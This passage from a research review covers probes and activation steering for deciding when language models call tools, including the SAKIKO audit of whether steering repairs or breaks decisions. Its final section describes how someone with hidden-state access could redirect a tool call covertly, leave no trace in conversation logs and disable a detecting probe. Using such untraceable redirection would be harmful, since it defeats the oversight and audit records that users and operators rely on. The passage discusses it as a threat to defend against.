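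The probe does best in the middle of the range. In the last column it has the lowest accuracy but also the fewest calls, so neither approach is clearly better there. Two cut-offs gave the same result because the stated scores were often identical. The probe was trained on 900 labelled examples, which gives it an advantage over the confidence measures, which needed no training.

Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of outcomes didn't reduce calls as the probe did. After training on 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 1.00 calls per task, compared with 0.94 before training and 0.58 with the probe at τ = 0.5. Sun and colleagues note that a better training objective might work better.

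### Fewer searches, but because of the probe?

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the six sets of factual questions on which they had tested the probe's transfer, using probes trained on each set. These are the sets used with Search-o1, a system in which the model searches the web while working out an answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297 across 250 questions, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On NQ, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped by 2.8 points.

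A prompt that called tool use mandatory had almost the same effect as the probe on several sets:

| Question set | Default: accuracy / searches | "Mandatory" prompt | Probe&Prefill, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% / 670 | 36.0% / 312 | 39.2% / 297 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% / 802 | 26.0% / 367 | 28.8% / 404 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% / 829 | 20.4% / 362 | 20.4% / 431 |

By default, the model searched about three times per question on these sets. The mandatory prompt more than halved that without using information about individual questions, so much of Probe&Prefill's reduction in searches probably comes from stopping repeated searches rather than from recognising which questions need a search. Sun and colleagues' summary doesn't show this for 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA because it compares Probe&Prefill with the most accurate prompt, which used more searches. Probe&Prefill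 was up to 3.2 points more accurate than the mandatory prompt on these sets (eight questions out of 250), but its best setting was chosen on the test questions.

### Replacing the model's choice of tool

An application could also use the hidden state to overrule the model's choice of tool. Wu and colleagues tried this in an airline trial, where the effect on the success rate ranged from a 30-point drop to a 5-point gain.

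This is unsurprising given their results on single calls. On BFCL, the nearest vector was right less often than the instruction-tuned models themselves, so overruling every call would introduce more errors than it removed. Overruling only when the similarity gap is small also has a drawback, because the vectors then barely favour one tool over the other. A small gap is therefore a better reason to ask the user than to switch tools.

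### Changed decisions and repaired decisions

Steering can replace one wrong decision with another. For example, a model that called a tool when it should have declined the request may, after steering, ask the user a pointless question instead. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, developed an audit called SAKIKO to detect such cases. They applied it mainly to When2Call, where a model can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or decline.

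The method uses a separate correction for each kind of mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. For each kind, it trains a linear probe, called the router, on the hidden state at the last prompt token. When the router detects the mistake, the method runs the prompt again and adds a vector made for that mistake at an earlier layer. In the main tests, the vectors come from gradients, which show how a small change in the hidden state would raise the score of the correct action relative to the wrong one.

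The audit then sorts the outcomes. A wrong decision can stay the same, become correct (A cases) or change to a different wrong action (O cases). A correct decision that the router flags by mistake can survive or break (B cases). Most evaluations report only the net gain, A − B. Li and Li add two further measures:

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

breakage = B / number of correct decisions

They calculate breakage twice, once over all correct decisions and once over only those that the intervention touched.

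In Phi-3.5-mini, the router flagged 200 wrong decisions. Steering corrected 107 of them, made 46 wrong in another way and left 47 unchanged. The target-hit rate, which is the share of changed wrong decisions that became correct, was therefore 107/153, or 70%. The router also flagged 93 correct decisions, and steering broke 52 of them. That is 56% of the correct decisions it flagged and 20% of all 264 correct decisions. The net gain was 55 correct decisions, or about ten percentage points of accuracy on 548 test items. Raising the router's cut-off to 0.9 didn't help, as steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

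The same change of action can fix a mistake, replace it with another, or break a correct call. Suppose steering makes the model ask the user a question instead of searching for flights. If the user hasn't given a departure city, the question fixes the mistake. If the user wants information that the tool can't provide, the model should have declined, so the question is another mistake. If the request was complete, the search was correct and steering has broken it.

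When a model can only call or not call, leaving the wrong action always means reaching the right one, so the target-hit rate is 1 by definition. Experiments that count only calls and text answers, such as those by Gong and colleagues, therefore can't show whether a correction replaces one wrong action with another. Breakage can occur in any setting. AMCS, Shi and colleagues' method for cancelling the bias towards calling, also made most models miss some needed calls.

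### Which corrections passed

Li and Li first checked whether the effect depended on the vector's direction. On Phi-3.5-mini, the net gain was 55 with the chosen vector, 14 with a random or reversed one and 3 at the wrong layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen vector gained 79, while ten random vectors averaged 25 and reached at most 50. Random vectors probably help because the router picks out decisions that are likely to be wrong, so almost any disturbance will correct some of them.

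Two models failed this check. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vector gained 12 decisions, fewer than the reversed vector (19) or the average random one (29). Steering can therefore produce a net gain even when it is unrelated to the intended correction.

For three other models, Li and Li fixed the vectors, cut-offs and strengths before opening the test data. They tested one mistake, calling a tool when the model should decline. To pass, an intervention had to meet ten conditions. Among other things, it had to

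- have at least 30 errors to work on
- beat 59 random vectors of the same length at the 5% level
- reach a target-hit rate above 0.5 even at the lower end of its 95% interval
- break at most 5% of all correct decisions.

A further condition concerned the target gain, (A − O) / number of errors, which had to be positive across its whole interval.

| Model | Errors | Became correct | Became wrong in another way | Target-hit rate | Target gain (95% interval) | Verdict |
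|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.43) | Passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.20) | Failed |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) | Failed |

In all three models, the chosen vector corrected far more decisions than any random one; the best random vectors corrected 8, 2 and 0. The two failures therefore show only that the samples were too small to establish that steering usually led to the right action, not that steering had no effect. Li and Li estimate that at a target-hit rate of 0.58, they would need 245 changed decisions to rule out 0.5, and Qwen3-4B provided 64. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, was not tested because it had only 29 of the required 30 correct reference decisions.

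Even for Qwen3-8B, which passed, steering touched only six of the 211 correct decisions and broke none of them. If steering breaks each decision it touches with probability r, the chance of breaking none of the six is (1 − r)⁶. This chance is still 5% at r = 0.39, so the true rate could be as high as 39%. Li and Li calculate that lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 touched decisions with no breaks. Qwen3-8B passed only on the weaker measure, breakage among all correct decisions, and no model passed on the stricter one.

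Steering also had no proven advantage over changing the output scores directly. On Qwen3-8B, that simpler method corrected 37 decisions and turned 21 into other mistakes, compared with 38 and 14 for steering, and the differences could be due to chance. Li and Li got both results by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to four prepared responses. The model didn't write the calls itself, so correcting its decision to call a tool doesn't guarantee a usable call.

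They also found that the best layer for detecting a mistake may be a poor place to correct it. The router's accuracy was nearly constant across a range of layers, but vectors estimated at the same layers went from useful to no better than noise.

### Redirecting calls without a trace

Anyone who can correct a tool call by changing a model's hidden states can also redirect the call to a different tool. Wu and colleagues warn that an operator with this access could change a consequential call without leaving any sign in the response. The steered model names a listed tool and often writes arguments that suit it, so the call would look like the model's own choice in a log of the conversation.

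A probe on the finished call might detect that it doesn't fit the request, but these studies tested their probes on ordinary errors, not on steered calls. An operator with this much access could also switch the probe off. Wu and colleagues recommend separate checks on which tools a model may use and which arguments it may pass. These checks run outside the model, so they can block a forbidden call whatever caused it, but a redirected call within the model's permissions would still go through.
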